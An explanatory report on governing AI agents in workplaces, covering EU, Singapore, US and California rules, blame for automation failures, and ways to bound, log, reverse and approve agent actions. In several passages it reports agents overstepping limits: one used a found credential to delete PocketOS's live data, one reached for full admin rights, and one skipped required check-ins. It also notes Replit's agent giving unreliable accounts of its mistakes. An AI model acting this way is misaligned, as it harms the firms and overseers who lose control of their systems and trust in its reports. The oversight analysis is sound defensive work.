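The figure may also be less alarming than it sounds. In the survey, 77% of respondents said their companies used agents minimally or not at all, and a company without agents has little need for mature governance of them. The other 23% used agents at least moderately. If most of these companies had mature governance, control was roughly keeping pace with use. Otherwise, most of the heaviest users were running agents without it. The report doesn't give this overlap, which would be more useful than either percentage. But 74% of companies expected at least moderate use within two years, so many of those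 without mature governance would soon need it.

Surveys by consultants and vendors call for particular caution, because a finding that most firms are unprepared helps them sell their services. Deloitte, for example, invites visitors to its survey page to "Start your Agentic Journey with Deloitte". Its sample is also unusual, because every participating company already used AI daily and every respondent helped to decide on, manage or oversee their company's AI work. These respondents know more about the subject than most people, but they were partly assessing their own work.

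Legal 500's *Agentic AI In The Workplace* (2026) reports that only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance in place. Respondents may interpret "right" and "mature" differently, and both figures record managers' opinions. A better test would be to ask a company for a list of its agents and compare it with the activity on its systems.

### What EU law requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act describes in some detail what oversight should involve. Its strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these duties fall on providers, who develop a system or have it developed, and others on deployers, the organisations that use it at work.

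The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe stop. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy.

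The European Commission's text of *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

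These articles cover understanding, means and authority, which are most of what effective control requires, but neither explicitly covers time. An employer could give a trained engineer a stop button and permission to press it, along with far more output than she can read, and plausibly argue that it had complied with the law. A regulator could plausibly reply that "necessary support" includes enough time, or that nobody can oversee a system effectively at that pace.

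The provision on automation bias looks weaker because it relies on awareness, which is a modest safeguard. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of incidents or worrying practices were more likely than others to approve actions without close review. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar warning that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

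### Which agents the EU rules cover

Some high-risk systems are built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. The others are stand-alone systems whose use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, and classification depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system. A provider can't avoid the high-risk classification just by requiring a person to approve the system's output. It can claim an exemption for minor tasks, such as narrow procedural ones, unless the system profiles people.

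The draft guidelines also mention agents. The Commission treats several linked actions or components as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A company therefore can't avoid the rules by having one agent collect job applications, another score them and a third write the rejections.

For employment, the list covers recruitment and several kinds of decisions about existing staff. It includes systems that allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics" and systems that monitor and evaluate workers (quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*). The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples.

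| System | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assigns shop or warehouse shifts by ranking workers on punctuality, ratings and declined shifts | Yes | It allocates work according to behaviour and affects pay |
| Distributes a law firm's cases according to hours billed and speed of replies | Yes | It affects working conditions and careers |
| Schedules job interviews | No, exempt | It does a narrow procedural task |
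| Tracks parcels and tells an employee when one goes off its route | No | It supports the work and does not evaluate workers |

Suppose a courier company replaces its parcel tracker with an agent that reroutes parcels without asking anyone, and one night it sends 4,000 of them to the wrong depot. Articles 14 and 26 don't cover the agent, because its purpose, moving parcels, isn't on the list and it isn't part of a regulated product. The lack of human approval makes no difference, because on the Commission's reasoning human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. The company therefore has no duty under these articles to give anyone the power to stop the agent, although it may still owe its customers compensation under their contracts.

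If the company later adapted the agent to score drivers and gave those with low scores fewer shifts, that use would be on the list, so the duties would apply.

The coding agents in the opening example fall outside the high-risk rules for the same reason as the parcel agent. But if the engineer's firm used an AI system to score engineers on their output and give the best projects to the top scorers, that system would probably be high-risk. The firm would then have to provide proper oversight of the scoring system, though still not of the coding agents.

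As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies yet, so European employers do not have to comply with Articles 14 and 26. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed key obligations. The National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, a delay of 16 months. For systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. By comparison, the share of professional developers using Claude Code at work more than doubled in about half a year in JetBrains' surveys.

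### Guidance and law elsewhere

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which a minister announced at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), calls it the first of its kind. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), the framework has four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people "meaningfully accountable", putting technical controls in place and enabling users to act responsibly.

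Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI would cover the courier's agent. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that it applies to every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including those that buy them from someone else. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA updated the framework on 20 May, four months after its launch, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Guidance is easier to revise than a law, but a company faces no penalty just for ignoring it.

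The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, also relies on voluntary guidance. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework advises organisations to keep an inventory of their AI systems and define who oversees them. In early 2026 NIST began work on standards for agents, including how agents should identify themselves and how organisations should authorise their actions. Such standards could help where organisations have no list of their agents or where agents use people's accounts, but they would not settle who pays for the damage an agent causes.

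A state law can reserve a decision for a person. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, a health insurer may not let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified clinician must make that decision, after considering the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. An agent could still collect the records and draft the refusal, but the insurer would break the law if its clinicians signed these drafts without considering the history and recommendation. A patient might find this hard to prove.

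Many other rules are less explicit. The report that Legal 500 summarises examines where rules on workplace AI are written as if a human makes the decisions. This becomes a problem when an agent writes to staff from a company email address. Another article in the National Law Review discusses whether such an agent could commit the company to granting leave, as a human manager can. If so, the employee may be entitled to leave that no person approved.

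### When the nearest person takes the blame

The same National Law Review article argues that because an agent can't be held accountable, responsibility for its mistakes "falls on the employee who deployed the AI agent". It advises employers to adopt policies requiring employees to verify the accuracy of what agents produce. Such a rule is simple and probably attractive to many firms, but it can also make one person responsible for a system that other people set up.

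*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over the system, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators' other readings suggested there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the operators hadn't designed the control room and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

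Another is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to two relatively junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. Under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so by those standards only the pilots had failed.

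Elish objects that public accounts concentrated on the mistakes the operators and pilots made and neglected the choices of designers, managers and regulators. She writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how often this happens. She also describes an exception, in which the press blamed the software after a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. By the time those accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The person nearest an accident is probably most exposed to blame in the first days after it, before anyone has had time to investigate.

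Suppose one of the three pull requests the engineer merged in the opening example charges customers twice, and her firm has a rule that employees answer for whatever their agents produce. She started the agents and merged code she had not read, so she is at least partly to blame. How much depends on what else she could have done. If each of the three changes was 900 lines long and she could read 300 lines an hour, checking them properly would have taken nine hours. If her manager expected all three by evening, nobody could have done what the rule required. If she could have left two of them until the next day without being penalized, it is much fairer to blame her.

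Employers still have a good case for keeping responsibility with named people. Elish herself accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way. An engineer who knows she'll have to explain a change has a reason to read it, and she loses that reason if everyone can say the agent did it. The company has to answer to the customers it overcharged, so it needs someone who can explain what happened.

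Some employers might prefer to assign responsibility to the agent, but it has no job or money to lose and can't be relied on to explain its own mistakes, as Lemkin found with Replit's agent. Sharma wants companies to treat agents as "accountable actors", but by this he means documenting their roles, reviewing their access and keeping their activity visible. These measures are worth taking because they would make an agent's actions traceable.

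The employer's argument is strongest when the named person can act on the responsibility. The threat of blame may persuade an engineer to read more carefully, but it doesn't give her more time to read, and it may tempt her to hide a mistake. The argument also applies to the executive who chose the output target and the person who decided what the agent's credentials allowed. If accountability improves decisions, the firm should want them to answer for theirs too. A rule that names only the person who started the agent gives everyone else less reason to be careful.

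### What workers can ask for

Workers have good reason to want a say before such rules take effect. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2025), in *AI at Work*, cite an OECD survey in which over 70% of managers said their firms used at least one automated tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees. They also cite a European Commission survey in which workers overwhelmingly supported rules on AI in the workplace.

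Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives that they will be subject to a high-risk system before using it in the workplace. It does not require employers to negotiate with them or obtain their agreement. The duty to inform, too, will apply to stand-alone systems only from December 2027.

The right also covers few of the changes that agents are making to jobs. The courier would have to tell its drivers about an AI system that scored them. The engineer's employer would not have to tell her that she was about to spend her days supervising coding agents, because those agents are not high-risk and do not make decisions about her. Yet supervising agents might change her working day more than being scored would change the drivers'. The National Law Review article advises employers to involve staff when they introduce agents, but presents this as a way to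 build trust, not as a duty.

Stronger rights have to come from outside the Act. Article 2(11), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows EU countries to keep or introduce laws that better protect workers against employers' use of AI, and to encourage collective agreements that do the same. A union could ask for terms that the Act leaves out, such as paid time for checking agents' work, or a promise that the firm will look at targets and permissions before it disciplines the person who clicked "allow".

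## Which limits on agents give people control without constant approvals?

A firm can reduce the number of actions that need approval by restricting what an agent is able to do. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. The most common wish, in 66% of the 175 answers they sorted, was for more reliable agents, such as ones that understand the whole project or check their own work. But 59% asked for something that would help even when an agent gets things wrong. One developer wanted autonomy to be "bounded, observable and reversible", and would give an agent broad freedom if it would be hard for the agent to cause "a large, silent failure".

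In 34% of the answers, developers asked for agents that are bounded, meaning they can act only within set limits. In 35% they asked for agents that are observable, so people can see what they do and why, and in 19% for agents that are reversible, so people can contain or undo their mistakes. Developers seem to want limits mainly as a condition for delegating more. Of the 90 who also named one thing they would fix or add, 32% mentioned limits when asked about autonomy, but only 12% did when naming that improvement. Part of the difference may be due to asking for only one improvement. The answers show what would persuade developers to delegate more, which may not be what prevents the most damage.

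### Bounded: what the agent is able to do

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends that an agent's everyday account should be able to read but not change anything outside its own workspace. If a new version of the booking software fails after its release, the agent can read the logs, compare the running version with the intended one and check whether the service is responding. To restore the old version, it has to request that one operation, naming the service, the version and the expected effect. A person or a separate check approves the request, and the permission expires once the operation has run.

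Restricting an agent's read access as tightly as its write access can be a mistake. Jarmak cites one organisation's account of a year with internal agents, in which agents that could see too little made decisions from partial information, while those with broad permissions turned small mistakes into large ones. But an agent can pass on anything it has read, so passwords and customer data need their own limits.

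Limits that give people control without constant approvals have to be enforced outside the model. In a test of *Hedwig*, a prototype coding agent, researchers gave Claude Code written instructions to ask before making certain changes to a program. A second model judged that four of the changes required a question. Claude Code asked about two and made the other two without asking. Hedwig, in which a separate program also decides when to ask, asked about all four, along with two unnecessary questions. This was a single run on two small tasks, so the error rate means little, but it shows that a written instruction can fail without anyone noticing. If a developer tells Hedwig never to write to the folder of live settings, the separate program blocks any attempt.

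Test systems also need to be separated from live ones by access, not just by name. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data was working in a test environment, but it found a credential there that gave it access to the live system. Jarmak warns that a list of an agent's tools will miss such indirect routes. An agent that can't delete a backup directly may still be able to do so by taking on an administrator's role, editing the access rules or getting a more powerful program to delete it.

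Firms also have to decide whose account an agent uses. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists build and run large computations on shared computers. Each agent works under its user's identity and has no privileges that the user lacks, so the facility always knows whose job is running. But the facility's scheduler and audit trail record an agent's job as if the user had submitted it. The arrangement also gives the agent all the user's access, which was part of the problem in the December outage at Amazon's cloud business.

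A separate account for each agent, tied to a named person and with fewer permissions than that person has, would solve both problems. It would also give firms many more accounts to track.

Jarmak suggests testing that limits block forbidden actions and allow approved ones. The everyday account should fail when it tries a forbidden change. The account with temporary permission should succeed at the one approved operation and fail at related ones, such as deleting a service it is only allowed to restart. A firm should repeat these tests whenever roles or tools change. Jarmak had built a queue to hold an agent's actions until a person approved them, but an audit found scripts that went ahead without approval when a component was missing.

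Jarmak found no controlled comparison of these containment practices, only incident reports and accounts from single organisations. The lack of a comparison matters less here than it would for a training course, because a firm can test in a minute whether its database rejects a forbidden deletion. It is harder to know how much useful work the restrictions will slow down.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 53% of developers said they restricted what their agents could access. Developers who gave agents more autonomy were no more likely to use this or any other safeguard.

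### Observable: what the agent did

A useful log records what the agent was asked to do, what it tried, which account it used, who or what approved the action, and what changed. The agent's own explanation can't replace this record. Jarmak treats an agent's claim to have finished as no more than a sign that there is something to check.

Recording everything can conflict with users' privacy. In Pegasus AI Studio, the facility always records how much each person's agents run and what they cost, but it keeps the text of conversations and the commands agents run only if the user agrees. A facility with this policy can see that somebody's agent has become expensive, but may not find out exactly what it was doing. Employers will often need to keep a record of the commands run by agents that can change live systems, and should tell their staff that they do.

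People can't read logs all day, so the system has to draw their attention to unusual activity. Pegasus AI Studio flags a computation step that has run for at least ten minutes and more than five times its usual duration. The developers added this check after a download that normally took seconds occupied a machine for forty minutes while the screen showed no failure. A spending alert could work the same way. If a type of task usually costs $4, an alert at $20 would reach somebody long before the monthly bill.

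Developers most want an agent to check in about problems they have already seen. Among those who had stepped in because an agent was using too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. Among those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked for, 59% wanted it to check in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others. A team that has not yet had an agent overspend may therefore not think to set a spending alert.

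### Reversible: what people can undo

Small changes are easier to reverse. If one of the engineer's 900-line pull requests contains a faulty price calculation, reverting the pull request also removes everything else in it, including features that customers may have started to use. If the agent had split the work into ten changes, she could revert only the one with the faulty calculation.

Staged release limits how many people a fault reaches. If a firm with 50,000 customers gives a new version to 1% of them first, a fault that charges customers twice would affect 500 people instead of all 50,000. This helps only if someone compares charges with bookings before the next stage begins. A one-hour trial will miss a fault that only appears at the end of the month.

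Backups protect against deletion as long as the agent can't delete them too. Jarmak's rule is that no credential the agent can reach should allow it to erase or overwrite a backup, or shorten the time the firm keeps it. The agent may still check when the last backup was made. The firm also has to practise restoring its backups, since an untested backup may be incomplete. Jarmak suggests rehearsing any change to a database's structure, and its reversal, on realistic data.

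AWS advises customers to record the state of a system before each agent action so they can restore it. This suits settings and single records, but copying a large database before every small change would be slow and expensive. AWS sells the infrastructure these agents run on, and it presents no results to support its design advice.

A stop switch prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones. It should also cancel the agent's credentials, because closing the window on the engineer's screen may not stop a command already running elsewhere. Such a switch is useful against an agent that is slowly running up a bill, but it would have come too late to save PocketOS's database.

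Some effects of an agent's actions can't be undone. A firm can refund a wrong payment and replace a leaked password, but it can't make a leaked medical record private again. Protection against such effects has to be in place before the agent acts.

### Approval by risk

Under approval by risk, who or what approves an action depends on how much damage it could do and how hard that damage would be to undo. Wu and colleagues propose three groups: low-risk actions that go ahead, risky actions that need approval, and actions that an agent may never take. The table applies this idea to the firm that sells booking software. The assignments are illustrative, and another firm might reasonably group the actions differently.

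| Action | What could go wrong | Who or what approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project | Little, if passwords and customer data are out of reach | Nobody each time; the permissions already allow it |
| Edit code in a separate copy | Bad code, which the firm can discard | Nobody beforehand; code review comes before the merge |
| Install a package in the test environment | A harmful or broken package; the firm can rebuild the environment | An automated check against a list of permitted packages |
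| Release a new version to customers | Wrong charges or an outage until someone restores the old version | An engineer, for one named version and a staged release |
| Delete customer records | Permanent loss | A named person who has seen which records and how many, with a second person's agreement |

If 48 of an engineer's 50 daily prompts concern the first three rows, she has two decisions left and can spend ten minutes on each. She may still not use that time well, since fewer prompts did not make people more careful in Yan's experiment. The remaining prompts therefore also have to state the possible consequences. "Delete 4,212 customer records, last backup nine hours ago" is easier to judge than a line of database code.

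The same tool can often perform actions from several rows. A program that lists the files on a server may also delete them, so permission to use the whole program is too broad. Jarmak recommends setting limits on individual operations wherever the platform allows it. If it doesn't, the firm can put a narrower service in front of the platform or keep a person involved in destructive steps.

*Security Autonomy Matrix* describes an agent that removes fraudulent emails. The agent can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion may permanently remove a real message. The guide suggests that a security team keep a single record of what its agents may do alone, so that the team doesn't have to work this out from the settings of many tools. It cites a 2026 survey by the security training organisation SANS, in which 39% of organisations said they used generative AI for security work informally,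 with no policy.

Developers do not seem to settle on similar rules by themselves. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing or security work, explained about 2%. Two engineers on the same team may therefore give an agent very different amounts of freedom for the same job. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions.

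Pegasus AI Studio already uses rules like these. By default, its agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because a change there could alter the agent's permission settings. Submitting a workflow, which starts jobs on shared computers, always requires the user's approval, even if they have switched off prompts for routine commands.

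In one case, a reconstruction of the first images of a black hole had failed twice. An agent traced the failures to missing software packages, rebuilt the packages with the user's approval and resubmitted the work. All 55 jobs succeeded less than an hour after the first failure. The user had typed only two requests in the chat.

Thareja and colleagues chose this case themselves, and so far the system's main users have been its developers and their collaborators. This evidence shows that the rules work as designed, but not that users read a submission carefully before approving it.

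Some evidence supports concentrating people's attention on selected cases. Jarmak cites a 2025 study by Kale and colleagues in which escalating such cases to people detected about 15% more of an agent's hidden misbehaviour than blanket oversight did, at the same rate of false alarms. The study used an artificial test, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a working company.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

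People can also approve a whole sequence of actions at once. Jarmak suggests that one reviewed plan could authorise a fixed series of steps to release one version of one service. Deleting data, replacing credentials and changing access rules would still need separate decisions. If a release takes 12 commands, the engineer approves one plan she understands instead of approving each command separately.

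Plans also give developers an early chance to catch misunderstandings, which are the most common reason they step in. An engineer who sees in the plan that an agent will rewrite the payment system can object before it has written anything. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, though this doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

A plan can't cover what the agent does when something unexpected happens. No sensible plan for the routine task at PocketOS would have included the deletion that followed. Approving a plan therefore works best when the system grants permissions only for the steps in it, so that any other step requires a new request. If the plan is only text, with no permissions tied to it, approving it doesn't stop the agent from taking other steps.

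Many developers seem to prefer occasional check-ins over either a single approval at the start or constant interruptions. Of the 21 experienced users in the Hedwig survey, 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something was risky or unexpected. The Hedwig paper also cites a study of 48 people by Zhou and colleagues, in which 81% preferred checkpoints during the task over a single confirmation at the end.

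### Letting software approve

Anthropic's automated approval, which replaces most permission prompts, is designed to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's environment. For example, an agent at Anthropic that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the software stopped it. After a block, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. Sending secrets to an outside destination stays blocked, so the user has to turn off automated approval or run the command herself.

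Companies use it mainly to let agents work without someone at the keyboard. At Adobe, agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, then give finished pull requests to engineers. At Nuro, agents run research experiments overnight and have pull requests ready by morning. Gusto reports that the software has blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, and their accounts don't cover how carefully people read the pull requests.

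An engineer who reviews a pull request in the morning doesn't see everything the agent did overnight. Once approval is automated, nobody sees the agent's other actions unless someone reads a log.

A firm probably loses little by dropping human review of routine work, because the software stopped far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's test. But people who never see an agent's actions get no practice in judging them. A team could keep some of that practice by reading a random sample of its agents' logs each week.

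Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. A firm can make this review harder to forget by giving agents no standing permission to change production systems. The engineer then has to grant access for each change, even if she forgot to switch off automated approval.

### Autonomy earned by record

Some practitioners want agents to earn more freedom through good work. AWS suggests starting every agent at the lowest level of autonomy, promoting it slowly and demoting it immediately, and never letting good results elsewhere make up for poor safety. Jarmak would keep a separate record for each type of action, because hundreds of successful restarts don't show that an agent can safely replace credentials. A new model or a major change to the agent's instructions would also require a new assessment, because the old record describes a different system.

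In a DevOps.com article cited by Jarmak, Bala Priya C proposes that an agent could take an action without approval once people accept about 95% of its proposals unchanged. She offers no measurements to support the number.

A percentage is also hard to interpret without the number of cases behind it. An agent with 19 unchanged approvals out of 20 has an observed rate of 95%, but its long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. With 190 out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 91–98%.

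The larger problem is that approvals may reflect the reviewer's habits more than the agent's reliability. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so the average action would already qualify for automatic approval. In Anthropic's test, people who had answered 50 or more prompts approved about 95% of clearly dangerous commands, so even those could have qualified. Jarmak therefore wants teams to also record what happened after each action, including whether a restarted service became healthy and whether someone later had to reverse a change.

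Hedwig adjusts its autonomy after each decision the developer makes. It updates a score for similar actions, using features such as the size of the change, how much of the system it could affect, and earlier approvals and refusals. In the default settings of its demonstration, actions that score above 0.90 go ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also go ahead but appear in a summary the developer can inspect later, and only those below 0.20 need the developer's answer first. Approving several changes to a minor file makes questions about that file less likely, while refusing a few changes elsewhere makes questions there more likely. A developer can also withdraw trust from one area without resetting the rest.

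The design makes it easy to see and change what the agent may do alone, but because it learns from approvals, it could learn from careless ones. The researchers have tested it only with invented decision histories for a cautious and a permissive developer. The score does not yet account for whether an action can be undone.

Pegasus AI Studio's developers are collecting evidence that depends less on approvals. When a computation fails and the user runs it again, the system records how the new run ended and asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. The developers had no answers to analyse when they published, and they have not moved any type of action to their highest level, where agents act without confirmation.

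For some actions, an agent's record may never be long enough to justify removing human approval. To be 95% confident that an agent makes a disastrous mistake in fewer than one in 1,000 deletions, a firm would need about 3,000 deletions without such a mistake. At ten deletions a week, that would take almost six years, and the model would change many times before then. Jarmak therefore keeps human approval permanently for irreversible actions that could do wide damage, however good the agent's record is.

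## How can teams arrange their work so that people still decide?

A firm that keeps human approval for its riskiest actions needs approvers with the time, understanding and authority to refuse. Most advice on arranging this comes from software developers describing what works for them. Jarmak sorts evidence about coding agents into four grades, which help readers judge how far to rely on such advice. The table applies the grades to one common suggestion, a limit on how many agents a person runs at once. The examples in the last column are invented.

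| Grade | What it requires | What it could look like for the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | A controlled comparison, or a similarly specific measurement, of the claim itself | A firm randomly assigns engineers to run two agents or six, and compares how many planted faults they catch |
| Directional | Support for the mechanism or the direction of an effect, but not for the whole recommendation | An experiment without agents finds that people who switch between tasks miss more errors |
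| Corroborating | Case reports or practitioners' accounts that make the claim plausible | Several engineers say they review badly with more than three agents |
| Null or conflicting | A result that fails to show the expected effect or limits another claim | The firm's trial finds no difference |

Jarmak grades specific claims instead of whole sources, so several directional findings together don't justify a strong recommendation. Jarmak also decided the final grades alone, and no outside readers have tested whether they would assign the same ones. By Jarmak's definitions, developers' accounts of their own habits are corroborating evidence at best, and most of the practices they recommend have no stronger support.

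### A pace that people can keep up with

In *Your parallel Agent limit*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) sets his own limit at three or four agents. He found that three tasks he reviewed well gave him more usable code than six he half-supervised. In *The Orchestration Tax is You* (2026), he explains that anyone can start another agent with a sentence, but one person still has to judge all the results. He advises developers to run only as many agents as they can review properly. For most people, he says, that number is "a low single digit".

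Suppose an agent finishes a change every 40 minutes and an engineer needs 20 minutes to review one. Two agents produce three changes an hour, which takes up all her time. A third agent adds 1.5 changes an hour that she can't review. After eight hours, 12 changes are waiting, unless she has started to review less carefully.

The right number of agents depends on the work. Osmani writes that two new and difficult design problems are more exhausting than four routine migrations. He suggests starting with one agent fewer than feels right, and narrowing each agent's task before cutting the number of agents. If a developer's confidence in what she is accepting drops during a session, she has reached her limit. A firm-wide cap would ignore these differences, but it would be easier to enforce than advice to notice one's own fatigue.

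In *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*, Rémy Duthu (2026) describes how quickly a personal cap on the number of agents can go out of date. Duthu works at Mergify, which sells tools for merging code. In March he limited himself to two agents because a third needed more attention than he could give. By June he was running up to a dozen and felt less frazzled. The agents had become better at finishing a task alone, and a new screen showed him which ones were waiting for an answer. There were almost never more than two waiting at a time. In three weeks he closed about thirty tasks, many of them small chores that had waited for a month.

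Code review got worse, however. "I made my own output cheaper partly by making my teammates' review more expensive," Duthu writes. He had capped his agents at the number he could watch, but the team lacked time to review their work. A limit on how much work could wait for review would have addressed that directly.

In *The Final Bottleneck*, Armin Ronacher (2026), who created the web framework Flask, describes how the open-source project Pi limits incoming contributions. Pi automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust, and the project takes occasional breaks. By contrast, OpenClaw, another open-source project, had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026. Ronacher points out that many pull requests eventually become too out of date to merge.

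A company team could agree that when ten pull requests are waiting, everyone reviews before starting another agent. The agents would sometimes be idle, and the team would need an exception for emergencies. Pi's version of this rule also turns away useful fixes from strangers.

Mario Zechner, who created Pi, sees a benefit in human slowness. He argues that a person can add only so many mistakes to a codebase in a day, whereas a group of agents has no such limit (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*).

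Some companies want to remove the limit instead. Superset's *managing coding agents in parallel* sets a goal of 100 agents per person by the end of 2026. Superset, which sells software for running agents, agrees that people are the constraint, because someone has to review each agent's code and decide what it should do next. If each of the 100 agents finished one change a day, that person would have less than five minutes per change.

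Smaller changes can make individual reviews easier. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) advises teams to send back changes that are too large to read and to instruct their agents to keep changes small. Agarwal and colleagues cite older research that supports the direction of this advice. It found that the size of a change affected reviewers' load and ability to find defects. But splitting a 900-line change into nine still leaves 900 lines to read, and may make faults in how the parts work together harder to see. If a firm measures output by counting pull requests, the split would also make output appear to rise ninefold.

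Ranganathan and Ye recommend that organisations develop an "AI practice", a set of shared habits for using AI that includes pauses and a deliberate sequence of work. They observed the strain these habits are meant to relieve, but did not test the habits. Osmani's own habit is to decide how long a session will last before he starts any agents. For a two-hour session with three agents, he picks tasks whose results he can review in 30 minutes each, which comes to an hour and a half of review.

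Osmani reviews finished work in batches, because returning to a task after doing something else means reconstructing it from memory. Finished work therefore has to wait. Batching doesn't help with decisions that come up while an agent is working, which he found he could not postpone.

### Deciding in advance what people will review

Osmani believes that people have already stopped reading every line of code because there is too much of it. He wants teams to decide how much to check a change based on the damage it could do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. A change to a setting might need only automated checks and a glance. A change to payments would need tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person who owns that system.

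He recommends using two AI reviewers because of one engineer's trial of four tools on 146 pull requests. In 93% of the places where any tool flagged a problem, only one of the four did. The trial doesn't show that the extra flags were real faults, and in Yang and colleagues' test, combining different models found few additional bugs.

Practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' study expect that a risk-based policy will speed up routine changes and that requiring human approval for every change will cause delays. Agarwal and colleagues present this as a claim for others to test. A team also has to decide who classifies changes by risk. An author with a deadline has a reason to call her change low-risk, so it is safer to classify changes by the part of the system they modify.

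If a team doesn't decide in advance what needs review, reviewers choose what to skip when they are busiest. Osmani cites figures on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, an engineering analytics company. As their teams moved from light to heavy use of AI, the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31%. Osmani observes that nobody chose this. Teams with disciplined engineering practices had the same problems, which suggests that good general habits are not enough. Osmani acknowledges that Faros sells products in this market.

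Some experienced developers think people should check far less code. Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who now works alone, has largely stopped reviewing code, according to Osmani. He runs 20 to 30 agents and ships around 40 pull requests a day. He puts his effort into detailed plans, and an automated gate checks the code before it merges. Osmani considers this rational for someone with no large team or old system to look after, but expects more incidents if a team with many users copies him.

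Willison (2026) describes a much larger case, in which Jarred Sumner used agents to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in a different programming language in 11 days. The change added over a million lines, too many to review closely. Sumner relied on a test suite with a million assertions (statements of what the program should do) and on agents that criticised the code. He spent most of the time watching the agents' output for problems. When he found one, he changed the agents' process instead of fixing the code by hand.

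Claude Code has used the new version since June, and according to Sumner hardly anyone noticed. Sumner works at Anthropic, whose model wrote the code, so he isn't a neutral judge. The project was also unusually easy to check, because the old version and its tests defined the correct behaviour. A team that asks an agent for a new refund feature has no old version or existing tests to check it against.

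Willison argues that "eyeballing every line of code" has never been the most effective way to check a change. He says developers need to be able to confirm that an agent has done what they asked, and that reading the code is only one way to do so. He also quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who wants code written by Claude to meet a higher standard than code written by people. Almost all the safeguards Cherny lists are automated, including tests and security reviews. Laurie Voss, whom Willison also quotes, assumes that the cost of reviewing and fixing code will collapse just as the cost of writing it has.

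A team can read less of what its agents produce without checking it less, as long as the team has decided what replaces the reading. Even experts can start checking less without deciding to. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), Willison reports the "disturbing realization" that his professional work with agents had begun to converge with vibe coding.

A firm that sets a target for output can also set targets for the share of changes that people review and how carefully they review them. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the official measure captured the rise in merged pull requests but not the shift of review from people to software. An output target alone can therefore mislead, though this case doesn't show that a review target would have helped.

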